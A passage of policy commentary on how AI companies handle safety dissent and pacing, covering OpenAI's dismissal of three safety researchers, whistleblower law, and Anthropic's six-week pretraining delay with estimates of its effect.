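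OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard this is to judge from outside. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

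The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company needs to control sensitive information, especially if leaks could help others build dangerous models. But the dismissals may have the same effect on colleagues whoever is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who cannot tell which conversation with an evaluator broke the rules will probably talk to evaluators less. Five weeks later OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, and its protocols for the programme have sections on employee discussions and on resolving disputes. Clear rules in those sections could do a lot of good.

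California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients. Its wording also suits a known danger better than a strategic worry, because a researcher who suspects that the company is watching the wrong risk may have nothing specific to report.

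Organisations can protect that kind of disagreement by promising to answer it. Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to send objections to senior officials through the State Department's Dissent Channel, whose rules forbid retaliation and call for a reply. Fifty-one of them used it in 2016 to urge military strikes against the Syrian government. They got a hearing, but the administration did not change its policy. That may have been the right outcome, since dissenters are often wrong.

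Employees of leading AI companies have also spoken out together. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. This is good evidence that strategic concern survives inside the companies, but weaker evidence that staff feel free to oppose their managers, because the statement did not criticise any employer's decision and some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it.

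### A delay that no test required

In November 2026, Anthropic's leaders acted on a judgment of this broader kind. They delayed their next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei (2026) announced the decision on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic had declared the same month that it had met its threshold for automated research, but Amodei did not give that as the reason.

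Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training of its own models in the summer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's leaders had had their own incidents by November, but they acted without waiting for another. Their decision is the clearest case so far of strategic judgment leading an AI company to take a costly action without a test result to force it.

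It is uncertain how much a six-week delay would slow a company down. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Most of the time is not lost because other research continues while the big training run waits, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. In the same model, the 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

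The estimate of two to three days covers only one benefit. Amodei said the delay's main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The six weeks could be worth far more than the estimate if they prevent a theft, or almost nothing if the security work makes little progress.

Judgment without a threshold is also hard to check. On LessWrong, a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, but that assumes staff feel safe enough to do so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

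Amodei has said Anthropic will postpone the run further if necessary. He described the new standard only as higher than the old one, so the public will not be able to tell in January whether the company has met it. METR's six staff might be able to tell, if Anthropic shows them the security work and lets them publish what they find.
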